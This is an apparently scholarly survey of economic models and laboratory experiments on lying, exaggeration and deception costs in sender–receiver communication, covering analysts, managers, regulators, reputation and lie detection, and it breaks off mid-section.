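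Suppose the website gives a rating of "50%" to all the good products and a third of the bad ones, and "0%" to the rest. These ratings are accurate. If the website also gives "50%" to a few more bad products, a share ε of all products, its miscalibration is ε/2, at a cost of λε/2. If buyers purchase a share p of the products rated "50%", the extra sales are worth pε. Buyers can therefore trust the rating only if p is at most λ/2. At that limit, the website earns λ/4, which grows with λ until λ = 2, when buyers purchase everything rated "50%" and raising λ further has no effect.

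At λ = 1, there is also an equilibrium in which the website rates the same products "100%". Buyers know that only half of them are good and buy them all anyway. The website sells twice as much as it would with accurate ratings but loses 1/4 to the miscalibration penalty, so it earns 1/4 either way. Probabilities can thus be inflated too, and buyers can discount them just as they discount an analyst's ratings.

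With three or more kinds of product, a website facing a low penalty for miscalibration does best by making more extreme claims. In another of Guo and Shmaya's examples, a website that misuses its recommendation for an extra share ε of products adds 0.8ε to its miscalibration if its two messages are far apart, but only 0.5ε if they are closer together. Extreme claims are therefore easier to believe. Airbnb requires its "superhosts" to cancel fewer than 1% of bookings, so two cancellations within a short time are grounds for suspicion.

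A penalty for miscalibration makes claims reliable without making them as informative as they could be. High costs therefore have a different effect here than in Kartik's model, where the sender has to name an exact type and so can be truthful only by revealing everything. The website can be truthful while mixing good products with bad ones, as long as it states the proportions correctly, and it has no wish to separate them because it wants to sell both. In the best equilibrium for the website, buyers are indifferent about buying a recommended product, so even accurate forecasts don't benefit them.

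### Lying costs and deception costs together

Bertomeu and Cheynel put both kinds of penalty on the same sender, such as a manager who reports a company's worth to investors. The manager knows the true worth, s, and the amount, x, by which the accounting rules misstate it, so a report that follows the rules is s + x. For example, a company worth 5 might have to report 4 because the rules require it to write off its research spending at once. Reporting 5 would then count as a lie under the rules, even though it is the company's true worth.

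If investors pay P after hearing the report r, the manager's payoff is

P − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P − s)²

The lying cost, c, penalises departures from what the rules prescribe. The deception cost, e, penalises differences between the price and the true worth, so it measures deception against the truth and not against a convention. (In the full model, the manager may know the worth only imprecisely, and the manager's best estimate then takes the place of s in the last term.)

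The manager always wants a higher price, but the deception cost limits how much higher. The sum of the first and last terms is largest when the price is 1/e above the true worth. So if e is positive, the manager has the same incentives as Bertomeu's analyst with an inaccurate private valuation, where the bias is 1/e and the lying cost is c/e. Raising the deception cost brings the two sides' interests closer together and makes literal truth matter relatively less.

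Bertomeu and Cheynel look for equilibria in which each extra unit in the report raises the price by a fixed amount, β. The manager keeps raising the report until the gain from one more unit equals the two marginal costs:

β = c(r − s − x) + eβ(P − s)

Solving this for the report gives a constant plus

[(c + eβ)s + cx] / (c + eβ²)

The report thus mixes the true worth with the error in the rules, and the proportions depend on the penalties. Investors in turn choose β to make the best estimate of s from that mixture. If s and x are independent and each has a variance of 1, both conditions hold when

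eβ² + (2c − e)β − c = 0

This has one positive solution. When x averages zero, the manager exaggerates by β/c on average, and investors learn a share of the variance in worth equal to β times the weight on s in the report.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | β | Weight on the rules' error | Share of variance revealed | Average exaggeration | Manager's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
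| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 52% | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 72% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 99% | 9.1 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 99% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Without a deception cost, the manager has no reason to treat worth and error differently, and reports s + x + 0.5. Because worth and error vary equally, investors learn half of what there is to know about worth. A higher lying cost would reduce the exaggeration, but investors would learn no more.

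Adding a deception cost of 1 makes the manager filter out some of the error, and investors learn 72%. Exaggeration also rises, from 0.50 to 0.62, because investors trust the report more and each extra unit reported raises the price by more. The extra exaggeration does not increase deception, because investors know the average exaggeration and subtract it.

The lying cost, c, has the opposite effects, as it does for Bertomeu's analyst. When c falls from 1 to 0.1, investors learn 99%, but exaggeration rises to 9.1, about nine times the standard deviation of companies' worth. As c approaches zero, investors learn everything, but the manager's cost grows without limit.

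What investors learn depends only on the ratio of e to c, so the last two rows of the table are equally informative, but the manager's cost in the last row is about a fifth as high. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore recommend a very high deception cost and a moderate lying cost over a moderate deception cost and almost no lying cost. As e grows without limit in this example, the lying cost that minimises the manager's cost is 1, and the manager's average cost also approaches 1. If the rules measured worth less accurately, the best lying cost would be lower.

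The manager would not choose this policy, because a higher deception cost always leaves the manager worse off. A higher lying cost helps the manager as long as e is below about 1.4, because it curbs exaggeration that investors see through anyway. Managers may therefore prefer strict rules about wording to liability for misleading investors.

A third penalty can reduce the conflict. It grows with the product of the lie and the error in investors' beliefs, so it adds to the punishment when the two go in the same direction. It reduces the punishment when the lie corrects part of an error in the rules, as when the rules overstate the company's worth, the manager reports less than they prescribe, and investors still overvalue the company slightly. Used alone, this penalty makes the manager pass on exactly half of the rules' error, and investors learn 85%. Combined with a lying cost and a very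 high deception cost, it can bring investors close to full information at almost no cost to the manager. To set it correctly, an enforcer would have to know the true worth, the report that the rules prescribed and what investors believed.

The deception cost itself raises the same practical difficulty, because a regulator can compare a report with the rules but needs evidence about beliefs to find out whether it misled anyone. Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider only equilibria in which the price is a linear function of the report, and leave open whether other equilibria would be more efficient.

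### How the law divides the two

Legal systems use both kinds of penalty. Bertomeu and Cheynel give perjury and false-statement laws as examples of rules that can punish a literal falsehood without proof that it deceived anyone. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can also penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it. These penalties resemble the lying cost c.

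Damages in private lawsuits are closer to the deception cost e. Investors who sue over a misstatement typically have to establish loss causation, meaning that the misstatement caused the losses they claim. Under common law, plaintiffs often also have to show that they relied on what the defendant said. For instance, someone whose job offer is withdrawn usually cannot recover damages unless they acted on the offer, such as by resigning from another job. The two kinds of penalty can reinforce each other, since a lawsuit for damages is more likely to succeed after a regulator has found a factual misstatement. This interaction resembles the penalty on the product of lying and deception.

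A lying cost cannot deter misleading omissions, because the speaker has said nothing false, but consumer-protection law can. Machinima, a video network, paid people to feature Microsoft's Xbox in their YouTube videos and asked them not to reveal the payments. As Sobel recounts, there was no evidence that the reviews were false, but the FTC argued that presenting paid endorsers as independent reviewers was misleading. Viewers might have interpreted the same words differently if they had known about the payments.

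The FTC's 1983 policy treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads consumers acting reasonably and matters to what they do. The second condition makes the FTC's concept closer to what Sobel calls damage than to what he calls deception.

The second condition raises a problem for any policy that tolerates predictable exaggeration. Sobel points out that a "reasonable consumer" could mean one who takes claims literally, one who discounts them correctly, or a mixture. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's example with c = 0.1 and e = 1, investors who discount correctly value companies almost perfectly, but an investor who took the reports at face value would overestimate the average company's worth by 9.1. The case for tolerating lies to get more information therefore holds only if nearly everyone who hears them knows how much to discount them.

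## Where lying costs come from: detection, penalties and reputation

A fine hurts a liar only if somebody discovers the lie. An analyst tempted to publish a false rating will therefore compare the gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fine. If the rating would gain the analyst 10 and regulators detect one lie in five, the fine must be at least 50 to deter the lie. A fine of 25 would be as effective if regulators detected two lies in five, provided the analyst cares only about the average outcome.

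Regulators can't raise the chance of detection or the size of the penalty without limit. Detection takes staff and time, courts restrict fines, and nobody can pay more than they own. The expected penalty is therefore limited, even for the largest lie. Some penalties, such as dismissal, are the same regardless of the size of the lie.

### Penalties that do not grow with the lie

Suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the analyst wants the highest possible price, and any false claim costs the analyst an expected amount C, in the same units as the price. If C is at least 1, no lie is worthwhile. If C is less than 1, there is an equilibrium in which the analysts with the worst shares make the highest claims.

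Write P for the highest price that any claim brings. Types below P − C lie and claim to be above P. Types between P − C and P tell the truth and get exactly what their shares are worth. Types above P also tell the truth but get only P, because the client can't distinguish them from the liars. P must equal the average worth of everyone who claims to be above it, which gives

P = (1 + C²)/2

At C = 0.5, the highest price is 0.625, and types below 0.125 lie.

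In Kartik's model, high types pool at the top because a low type would have to tell a very large, and therefore very costly, lie to join them. With a fixed penalty, by contrast, the largest lie costs no more than the smallest, so the lowest types tell it because they have the most to gain.

Low types can also pool in Caskey's model of capped penalties. Bertomeu adds that analysts can use only two messages in that model when the distribution of types has full support, meaning that it excludes no value. This is partly because the cap limits how far prices can differ. If the penalty for lying never exceeds K, any analyst can get the highest price by accepting a penalty of at most K, so no two prices can differ by more than K. When some shares are worth far less than the highest price minus K, the client must be overpaying for them, so the analysts reporting on them must be pooling with others.

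Asking for less detail can make a limited penalty more effective. Suppose the analyst may say only whether the shares are above or below 0.5. The client pays 0.75 after "above" and 0.25 after "below", so a lie gains 0.5, and an expected penalty of 0.5 is just enough to deter it. The client's average squared error is then 0.021, compared with 0.057 in the equilibrium described above, where the penalty is the same but the analyst reports exact numbers.

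Penalties can also lead to other kinds of dishonesty. *Information versus Investment* estimates a model of managers who can misreport profits or distort their companies' investments. They misreport profits by 6.7% of sales on average. Disclosure rules could eliminate the misreporting, but managers would then distort investment more, and the average company would lose 1% of its value.

### Detecting a lie without imposing a fine

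Even without a fine, a receiver who discovers a lie can respond to it. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds a lie detector to the Crawford–Sobel model. When a claim is false, the receiver learns this with probability p before choosing an action, but does not learn the true type. True claims never set off the detector.

If the sender must name an exact type and detection is less than certain, full honesty can be an equilibrium only when the bias is at most 1/4 and p lies in a middle range:

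1/2 − √(1 − 16b²)/2 ≤ p ≤ 1/2 + √(1 − 4b²/(1 − 2b)²)/2

| Bias b | Detection rates that allow full honesty |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% to 99.7% |
| 0.12 | 6% to 97% |
| 0.20 | 20% to 87% |
| 0.25 | exactly 50% |

A low detection rate can be enough to deter lying because the receiver responds harshly to a detected lie. The receiver chooses 0 if the false claim was 0.5 or more, and 1 if it was below 0.5. With b = 0.12, a sender of type 0.38 prefers an action of 0.5. If the detection rate is 10%, claiming 0.5 leads to that action with probability 0.9 and to an action of 0 with probability 0.1. The sender's expected loss is 0.025, compared with 0.014 for telling the truth. Balbuzanov gives the example of a lawyer who declines to call a witness caught exaggerating their knowledge, but highlights the testimony of one caught feigning ignorance.

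Near-certain detection causes a different problem, because senders can lie in order to be caught. Suppose the detection rate is 99% and the receiver chooses 1 after detecting a false claim of 0.1. A sender of type 0.88, whose ideal action is 1, can get that action 99% of the time by claiming 0.1. If the receiver chose 0 instead, a sender of type 0 could claim 0.1 and lose nothing when caught, while getting a better action the rest of the time. Any action between 0 and 1 would also tempt some type to lie.

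Vague claims solve this problem. Suppose that a sender of type 0.1 says "between 0.1 and 0.95". The receiver takes this to mean 0.1, but chooses an action of 0.95 if the claim is detected as false. A sender of type 0.83 would like an action of 0.95 but cannot get it by making the same claim, because the claim is true for that type and the detector does not flag it. Balbuzanov shows that when vague messages are available, full honesty is possible at every detection rate above the lower limit.

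However, the receiver's harsh response is hard to justify. Nobody lies in these equilibria, so Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what the receiver believes after detecting a lie, and the receiver can assume an extreme type. After detecting a false claim of 0.6, it would be more natural to suspect a type slightly below 0.6, but then being caught would hardly matter.

Dziuda and Salas (2018) avoid this difficulty with an equilibrium in which some senders do lie, so the receiver can work out who they are. Their sender wants the highest possible action, whatever the truth is. Low types claim to be high types, while moderate and high types tell the truth (Sadakane and Tam, 2022, *Cheap talk and Lie detection*).

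With types spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a detection rate of 50%, types below 0.4 lie and claim to be above 0.6. The client pays 0.6 after such a claim if the detector doesn't flag it as a lie, and 0.2, the average value of the liars' shares, if it does. A liar therefore gets 0.4 on average, so every type above 0.4 does better by telling the truth. At a detection rate of 80%, only types below 0.25 lie, and they claim to be above 0.75.

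Analysts pay no fine for lying here, but an analyst of type 0.5 still has something to lose, because a client who caught the lie would assume the shares were worth 0.2. The lowest types have little to lose, so they keep lying.

Real lie detection also flags some honest people as liars. Sadakane and Tam cite psychological studies that report nearly 70% accuracy for some methods and 85% for trained interviewers. If true statements can be flagged as lies, a harsh response to flagged statements will sometimes punish honest senders, a possibility these models rule out.

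### Checks that the receiver has to pay for

If checking a claim is costly, the receiver will check only when they have enough reason to doubt it. In the earlier employer example, 30 of every 100 applicants are good, and the employer gains 1 by accepting a good applicant and loses 1 by accepting a bad one. Acceptance is worth 10 to any applicant. Suppose the employer can check a claim at a cost of 0.1, and a bad applicant caught lying loses 40.

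If nobody lied, the employer would not check, and lying would be safe. If the employer checked every claim, nobody would lie, and the checks would be wasted. In equilibrium, each side is indifferent:

- A check saves the employer 1 if the claim is false, so it is worth 0.1 only if one claim in ten is false. Alongside the 30 true claims there are about 3.3 false ones.
- A bad applicant gains 10 if the employer doesn't check and loses 40 otherwise, so the employer must check one claim in five.

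Raising the applicant's penalty from 40 to 90 would not reduce lying. The employer would check one claim in ten instead of one in five, and a tenth of claims would still be false. Lowering the cost of a check to 0.01 would reduce lying, leaving only one claim in a hundred false. Some lies would always remain, because without them the employer would stop checking and the applicant would start lying again.

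Sadakane and Tam study costly checks with no fine for lying, where a check reveals only whether the claim is true. The sender wants the receiver to take the highest possible action. When types are spread evenly, the equilibrium that is best for the receiver divides them into three groups. High types state their exact type truthfully. Low types imitate them, and the receiver checks these claims at random. Middle types make a vague but true claim, which the receiver never checks.

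Suppose a check costs the client 0.01, measured in the same units as squared error. This kind of equilibrium then has cutoffs at about 0.04 and 0.25. Types between the cutoffs say only that their shares are middling, and the client pays 0.14. The client treats exact claims as follows.

| Claim | Share of these claims that are false | How often the client checks | Price without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
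| 0.25 | 26% | 27% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 73% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1% | 87% | 0.99 |

The client checks the highest claims most often even though they are the most reliable. Believing a false claim of 1 would be so costly that a 1% chance that the claim is false justifies a check. The client also has to check often to deter lying, because the price for an unchecked claim of 1 is so high. A liar gets 0.14 on average from any of these claims, the same as from the vague one.

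The client's average loss, including the cost of checks, is about 0.009, compared with 0.083 if checks were impossible. Sadakane and Tam show that this improvement comes entirely from the threat of a check, which deters middle and high types from lying. The information that checks reveal adds no net benefit because the cost of checking cancels out its value.

The threat of checking works only if checks are cheap enough and the average type is not too high. Liars want the client to think them better than average. When the average is high, a claim can achieve this only if most senders who make it are honest, and such claims are too reliable to be worth checking.

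A check that revealed the true type would be less useful to the client. An analyst of type 0.2 who was caught claiming 1 would get 0.2, the same as for telling the truth, and so might as well lie. Sadakane and Tam find that no informative communication is possible in that case, even if both kinds of check cost the same. They suggest that fact-checkers might therefore do more good by giving verdicts on politicians' statements than by explaining the underlying issues. The argument relies on the assumptions that politicians care only about what the public concludes and that the public thinks the worst of anyone whose statement turns out to be false.

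In Shaver's *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (2025), the sender does not know how costly a check will be, much as a politician does not know which journalists will examine a statement. Types above a threshold tell the truth, and types below it pretend to be above it. Except in a knife-edge case, every message senders use is sometimes true and sometimes a lie, and the receiver sometimes checks each one. With three equally likely types, the chance of a check approaches 1 as the cost of checking approaches zero, yet the lowest type still lies because being caught reveals only that it is the lowest type, which telling the truth would also reveal. On average, what the receiver learns from checks is worth more than they cost, unlike in Sadakane and Tam's model.

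*The Limits of Verifiability* (Lizzeri, Lou and Perego, 2026) shows that making claims verifiable improves communication when the two sides' interests are far apart but hinders it when they are close. Hard evidence can be misleading, and an adviser may need to add an explanation that nobody can check.

### Reputation as a penalty set by the future

A client who catches an adviser lying may ignore that adviser's later advice. The cost of a lie then depends on how much the adviser still hopes to gain from being believed. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. An enemy may tell the truth for a while to build trust, then lie when enough is at stake.

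A simplified version has two deals. In each, the client chooses between two shares, and the adviser knows which is better. An enemy gains the amount at stake if the client chooses wrongly. After each deal, the client learns whether the advice was true. The client initially thinks the adviser is 60% likely to be a friend, which is enough to follow the advice in the last deal, although an enemy will lie in it.

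If the first deal is worth 10 and the second 100, an enemy who lies at once gains 10. The client then ignores the adviser and chooses wrongly half the time, so the enemy gains another 50 on average, or 60 in total. An enemy who tells the truth in the first deal and lies in the second gains 100. An enemy therefore waits to lie whenever the second deal is worth more than twice the first. The client then learns nothing from honest advice in the first deal, because friends and enemies both give it.

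If the client initially thinks the adviser is only 40% likely to be a friend, a good record has to be more informative before the client will trust it. In equilibrium, a third of enemies lie in the first deal, so an adviser who tells the truth in that deal is 50% likely to be a friend. The client follows that adviser's second recommendation one time in five, which is just enough to make enemies indifferent between lying in the first deal and waiting until the second.

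Honesty can also damage an adviser's reputation. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris showed that an adviser who shares the client's interests may misreport to avoid looking biased. Suppose half of all advisers are biased and always say "buy", while the others honestly report a private judgement that is right 80% of the time. Shares are equally likely to be good or bad. If an adviser says "buy" and the shares are good, the chance that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to 44%. If the shares are bad, it falls to 17%. An adviser who says "hold" must be honest, even if the advice is wrong.

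An honest adviser who thinks the shares are good therefore has to choose between helping the client now and being trusted later. If later decisions matter enough, the adviser says "hold". Clients who understand this learn little from "hold". In Morris's model, a strong enough concern for reputation can make current advice completely uninformative.

*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei 2020) considers a patient sender who advises a long series of receivers, each only once. Each receiver can see all past advice and whether it was true. The sender gains 1 when a receiver buys and loses c by lying, where c measures the sender's dislike of lying and is known only to the sender. In the basic model c is less than 1, so a sender of any type would lie to a receiver who believed everything.

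Suppose that 30% of shares are worth buying and that clients buy a share if they think the chance that it is worth buying is at least 50%. An honest analyst makes a sale 30% of the time and so earns 0.3 per period. If clients knew the analyst's lying cost, the analyst could not earn more than 0.3 in any equilibrium. The analyst would earn more by recommending all the good shares and three-sevenths of the bad ones, but clients can see only which recommendations were false, not whether the analyst is keeping to that rate.

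When clients are unsure about the lying cost, analysts with lower costs can earn more. If the highest possible cost is c₁ and the proportion of good shares is g, the most that a very patient analyst with cost c can earn is approximately

g[1 + (c₁ − c)/(2g + c₁(1 − 2g))]

With g = 0.3 and c = 0.2, this comes to 0.50 if c₁ is 0.8 and 0.53 if c₁ is 0.95. The limit as c₁ approaches 1 is 0.54, which is what the analyst would earn by committing to the ideal rate of false recommendations.

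The equilibrium that achieves these payoffs requires even the analysts who most dislike lying to lie occasionally, so that a single lie doesn't expose an analyst with a lower lying cost. That analyst can then exploit a good reputation, tell the truth for a while to rebuild it, and exploit it again.

Pei also allows for ethical analysts, whose lying cost is greater than the gain from a sale. The possibility of a more scrupulous analyst can reduce what unscrupulous ones earn. Moderately ethical analysts can imitate the most scrupulous ones, which makes them less willing to lie, so unscrupulous analysts have fewer opportunities to lie without standing out.

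### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

When the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly, the simplest threat is that the receiver will never listen again after a lie. *Relational Communication* (2019) finds that if the two can also pay each other, a single period of the harshest punishment can deter either side as effectively as any longer one. The sender punishes the receiver by revealing nothing. The receiver punishes the sender by choosing the highest or lowest decision compatible with the sender's incentives, and the sender may also have to make costly payments to signal the truth.

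Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, ask whether a client's threat to ignore an adviser who has lied survives if the two can renegotiate. With an adviser bias of 0.12, ignoring the adviser instead of acting on honest advice raises the client's loss per meeting from 0 to 0.083 and the adviser's from 0.014 to 0.098. Both would therefore rather forgive the lie and start again when the time came to punish it. An adviser who foresees this has little reason to fear the threat.

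Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the client then can't get close to the best possible outcome. A punishment can survive renegotiation only if it doesn't leave both sides worse off. If the client already has the best possible outcome, a punishment that hurts the adviser must therefore leave the client no worse off. But the client has only one best action for each type, so the client would have to keep taking the same actions, and the punishment wouldn't hurt the adviser.

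The client can get honest advice by giving up some of its benefit. In one arrangement, the adviser tells the truth and the client chooses an action between their ideals but closer to its own. For example, a client who hears 0.5 from an adviser with a bias of 0.12 might choose 0.54. In another, the adviser says 0.54 and the client acts as if that were true, knowing it isn't. If the adviser breaks the arrangement, the client can respond with lower actions for high types, which hurts the adviser more than the client.

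These results apply to two people who can renegotiate their agreement. A series of clients who each meet the analyst once, as in Pei's model, cannot easily renegotiate as a group.

### The last deal and the largest deal

A fine can deter lying in the last deal as well as in any other, as long as the regulator can still collect it. But a fixed fine is less effective in larger deals. With an expected penalty of 0.5 for any lie, 12.5% of the analysts in the earlier example lied. If each analyst were selling ten times as many shares, the same penalty would be a tenth as large relative to the gain from lying, and 45% would lie.

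Paid checks have the opposite effect. If the employer's gains and losses and the value of acceptance were all ten times larger, but the cost of a check and the liar's penalty stayed the same, the employer would check 71% of claims instead of 20%, and the share of false claims would fall from 10% to 1%. Detection without a fine also doesn't depend on future dealings, because the client responds to the lie within the same deal.

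Reputation protects least against lying in the last deal and in any deal large enough to outweigh all later ones. In Sobel's model, the enemy saves the lie for such a deal. In Pei's model, there is no last deal and all deals are equally large, so the analyst spreads the lies over time.

If an adviser and client know which meeting is their last, renegotiation also weakens the adviser's incentive to be honest at the meeting before it. The client could threaten to ignore the adviser at the last meeting to punish an earlier lie, but with a bias of 0.12, this would leave both worse off than in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. If they can renegotiate, they will talk at the last meeting whatever happened before, so the adviser has no more reason to be honest at the second-to-last meeting than at the last.

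## How reluctant people are to lie: the experiments

A dislike of lying would restrain an adviser even in the last deal, when there is no fine for lying and no reputation left to protect. To test whether people dislike lying, and how much, economists have paid volunteers more for lying than for telling the truth, with no penalty for lying.

### Lying to a stranger for money

Gneezy (2005), in *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, showed each sender two options for dividing money with an anonymous receiver. The receiver chose between them without ever seeing the amounts, guided only by a message from the sender saying which option would earn the receiver more. One option was always better for the sender and the other for the receiver, so a selfish sender who expected the receiver to follow the message would lie.

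The experiment had three versions, with 75 senders in each. In each version, another 50 people acted as "dictators". They faced the same amounts and picked an option for themselves and a passive partner, but they sent no message, so they could be selfish without lying.

| Sender's gain from the selfish option | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose the selfish option | First share divided by second |
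|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 40% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% | 58% |

Nine in ten dictators took an extra $10 at their partner's expense, but only about half of the senders did so when it required a lie. Senders lied less when the receiver had more to lose, and more when they themselves had more to gain.

Gneezy took this as evidence that people weigh a lie's benefits against its harm. Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, found that the same data fit the simpler hypothesis that some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome the lie brings. The dictators' choices show the share of people who prefer the selfish outcome in each version. Dividing the share of liars by this share gives the proportion of those people who are willing to lie for that outcome. Under the hypothesis, this proportion should be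 the same in all three versions. The proportions, shown in the last column of the table, differ by no more than chance could explain, and new experiments by Hurkens and Kartik did not reject the hypothesis either.

This is weak support because the samples are small. The true figure for the second version could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 75%. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, tested the hypothesis more directly by varying how much money each person gave up by telling the truth. They rejected the division into two types. Many people told the truth when it cost them little and lied when it cost them a lot, and the amount at which they switched varied from person to person.

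Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception: The Role of Guilt*, argue that guilt can also explain Gneezy's results, without any aversion to lying itself. A sender feels guilty about leaving the receiver with less than the receiver expected. The sender's message raises those expectations, so misleading a receiver causes more guilt than taking the money in a dictator game. If they are right, senders' reluctance depends on the receiver's disappointment and not on whether the message is true.

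Truthful messages also can't all be counted as honest, because a sender who expects not to be believed can mislead the receiver by telling the truth. Matthias Sutter later found that some senders do this. It was probably a minor problem in Gneezy's experiment, since 78% of receivers followed the message and most senders expected them to.

### A die that only the participant sees

In *Lies in Disguise*, Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013) ran an experiment with no receiver. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. They earned as many Swiss francs as the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody else could tell whether any one report was true, but honest participants would report each number about 17% of the time, so departures from that rate show how much lying there was overall.

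Of the 389 participants in the main version, 35% reported a five, 27% a four and only 6% a six, which paid nothing. Presumably nobody lies to earn nothing, so the people who reported a six were honest. Honest people roll a six one time in six, which means about 39% of all participants were honest. By a similar calculation, about 22% would have reported a five whatever they rolled.

Participants reported fours far more often than chance would predict, so some must have lied to earn four francs when they could have lied to earn five. This wouldn't happen if everyone either never lied or lied whenever it paid.

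Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this kind, with more than 40,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The maximum payment ranged from a few cents to about $50, and its size made almost no difference to how much people lied. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's participants were less honest, giving up about three-fifths of the possible gain. Their average report was worth 3.5 francs, compared with 2.5 if everyone had told the truth and 5 if everyone had claimed the maximum.

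Guilt towards a receiver is a less natural explanation here, since the money comes only from the experimenter's budget. But participants may still care what the experimenter thinks of them. Reporting a five makes a participant look more like a liar than reporting a four, which could explain the partial lies.

### Being honest and looking honest

People may avoid lying because they dislike the act itself or because they don't want others to conclude from their report that they lied. These motives predict different behaviour when the experimenter can see the true outcome, or when the best outcome becomes rarer.

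Suppose that 100 people, ten for each number from 1 to 10, draw a number and earn as many euros as the number they report. Most dislike lying too much to do it, but 24 of those with low numbers are willing. These 24 also care about looking honest, so each loses the equivalent of €5 times the probability that a report of the same number is false. If all 24 claimed a 10, then 24 of the 34 reports of 10 would be false, and a liar would do better by claiming a 9, which would arouse no suspicion. In equilibrium, the liars spread their claims across the high numbers so that none of them would gain by switching to another number.

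| Number claimed | True reports | False reports, about | Chance that the report is false | Euros left after the loss from suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 60% | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | 7 | 40% | 7 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 7 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 7 |

Now suppose that only one person in 100 draws a 10, and 11 draw each of the other numbers. A claim of 10 becomes so suspicious that only about 3 of the 24 liars make it. About 13 claim a 9, 6 claim an 8 and 2 claim a 7. But if the experimenter can see every draw, a false 9 is as easy to detect as a false 10, so a liar may as well take the full €10.

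A direct cost of lying that rises with the square of the lie's size also produces partial lies, but here the reason is that each extra unit of exaggeration adds more to the cost than the last. If that cost is €k times the squared distance from the truth, and each extra unit reported earns €1, a person exaggerates by 1/(2k) units, or up to the top of the scale if that is closer. The size of the lie should not depend on whether the experimenter can see the draw or on how many other people drew a 10.

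In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) tested both predictions. Participants drew a number between 1 and 10 and earned more for reporting a higher one. In some versions they drew it on a computer that recorded the result, and in others from an envelope that only they could look into. The most common lie was always the biggest available. Partial lies were more frequent when the experimenter could not see the draw and when the highest number was less likely. Both results suggest that a major reason people lie partially is to disguise the fact that they are lying.

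Abeler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by deriving predictions from many models and testing them in new experiments. In one experiment, participants could see either a high-paying or a low-paying outcome. Those who saw the low one lied less often when the high one was rarer, although neither the lie nor the gain from it had changed. The models that fit all the results combined a concern for appearances with a direct cost of lying. The direct cost is necessary because the audience sees only the report, so someone who cared only about appearances would have no reason to let the true outcome affect it.

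It is less clear how people want to be seen. Fries (2024), in *Signaling motives in lying games*, distinguishes the wish to seem not to have lied on this occasion from the wish to seem an honest person. In Fries's example, a professor receives messages from students who say they are too ill to take an exam. Some are ill, some have a different emergency, and others just want to avoid the exam. If emergencies become more common, a student who lies is more likely to have a good reason. The professor will then think better of the students who write in, even if more of them are lying.

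The two motives predict opposite reactions to other people's lies. If others lie more, a high report looks more suspicious, so people who want to avoid suspicion should lie less. But a lie is weaker evidence of bad character when lying is common, so people who want to seem good may lie more. Abeler and colleagues tried to raise participants' estimates of how many others lied, and lying fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance. In other experiments that Fries reviews, participants learned how much others had actually lied. This usually had no effect on average, because people who had underestimated lying began to lie more and people who had overestimated it began to lie less. That pattern fits a desire to seem good better than a desire to avoid suspicion.

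Either motive changes what the theory predicts for an analyst. In Kartik's model, an analyst's reluctance to give the top rating does not depend on how many others give it. An analyst who cares about appearing honest becomes more reluctant as more analysts give that rating, because clients grow more suspicious of anyone who does. Some exaggerators would therefore choose ratings just below the top, which no analyst gives in Kartik's equilibrium.

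### Exaggeration when the receiver can discount it

In the die-roll experiments, participants are paid whatever amount they report. Laboratory communication games are closer to the theory because they include a listener who can discount the speaker's claim, as a client can discount an analyst's.

Cai and Wang (2006) tested the Crawford–Sobel model with five possible types and several levels of bias. Senders revealed less as the bias grew, as the model predicts, but at each level they revealed more than the model's most informative equilibrium allows. Receivers also relied on the messages more than they should have. Economists call this overcommunication, and several other laboratories have found it.

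A dislike of lying would explain it, but so would limited reasoning. In what economists call level-k thinking, the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. A slightly more sophisticated sender adds the bias, b, and one who expects receivers to subtract b adds 2b. If most people stop after a few rounds of such reasoning, their messages exaggerate by a few multiples of b and still convey a lot, although nobody minds lying. (The k in the name counts rounds of reasoning and has nothing to do with the lying cost.)

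The two explanations are hard to tell apart from messages alone. With a lying cost of 0.5, senders in Kartik's model exaggerate by up to 2b, the same as senders who reason two rounds ahead. Under both explanations, senders also exaggerate more when the bias is larger, and their messages crowd at the top of the scale.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer therefore tracked the eyes of senders in a similar game. The senders' gaze patterns fitted the level-k account, and their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. The researchers interpreted this widening as a sign that working out how far to deceive someone is mentally hard. But pupils also widen with emotion, so the senders may also have felt uncomfortable about lying.

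### Cheap words and burned money

De Haan and colleagues ran a longer version of the game with 220 students in Amsterdam. Types ranged from 0 to 10, and the bias was 1, 2 or 4. In each of 45 rounds, a sender learned the type, named a number and could burn money, which meant giving up some of their own earnings in view of the receiver. Everyone could also look up what other pairs had recently done, which gave receivers a good chance to learn how much senders exaggerated.

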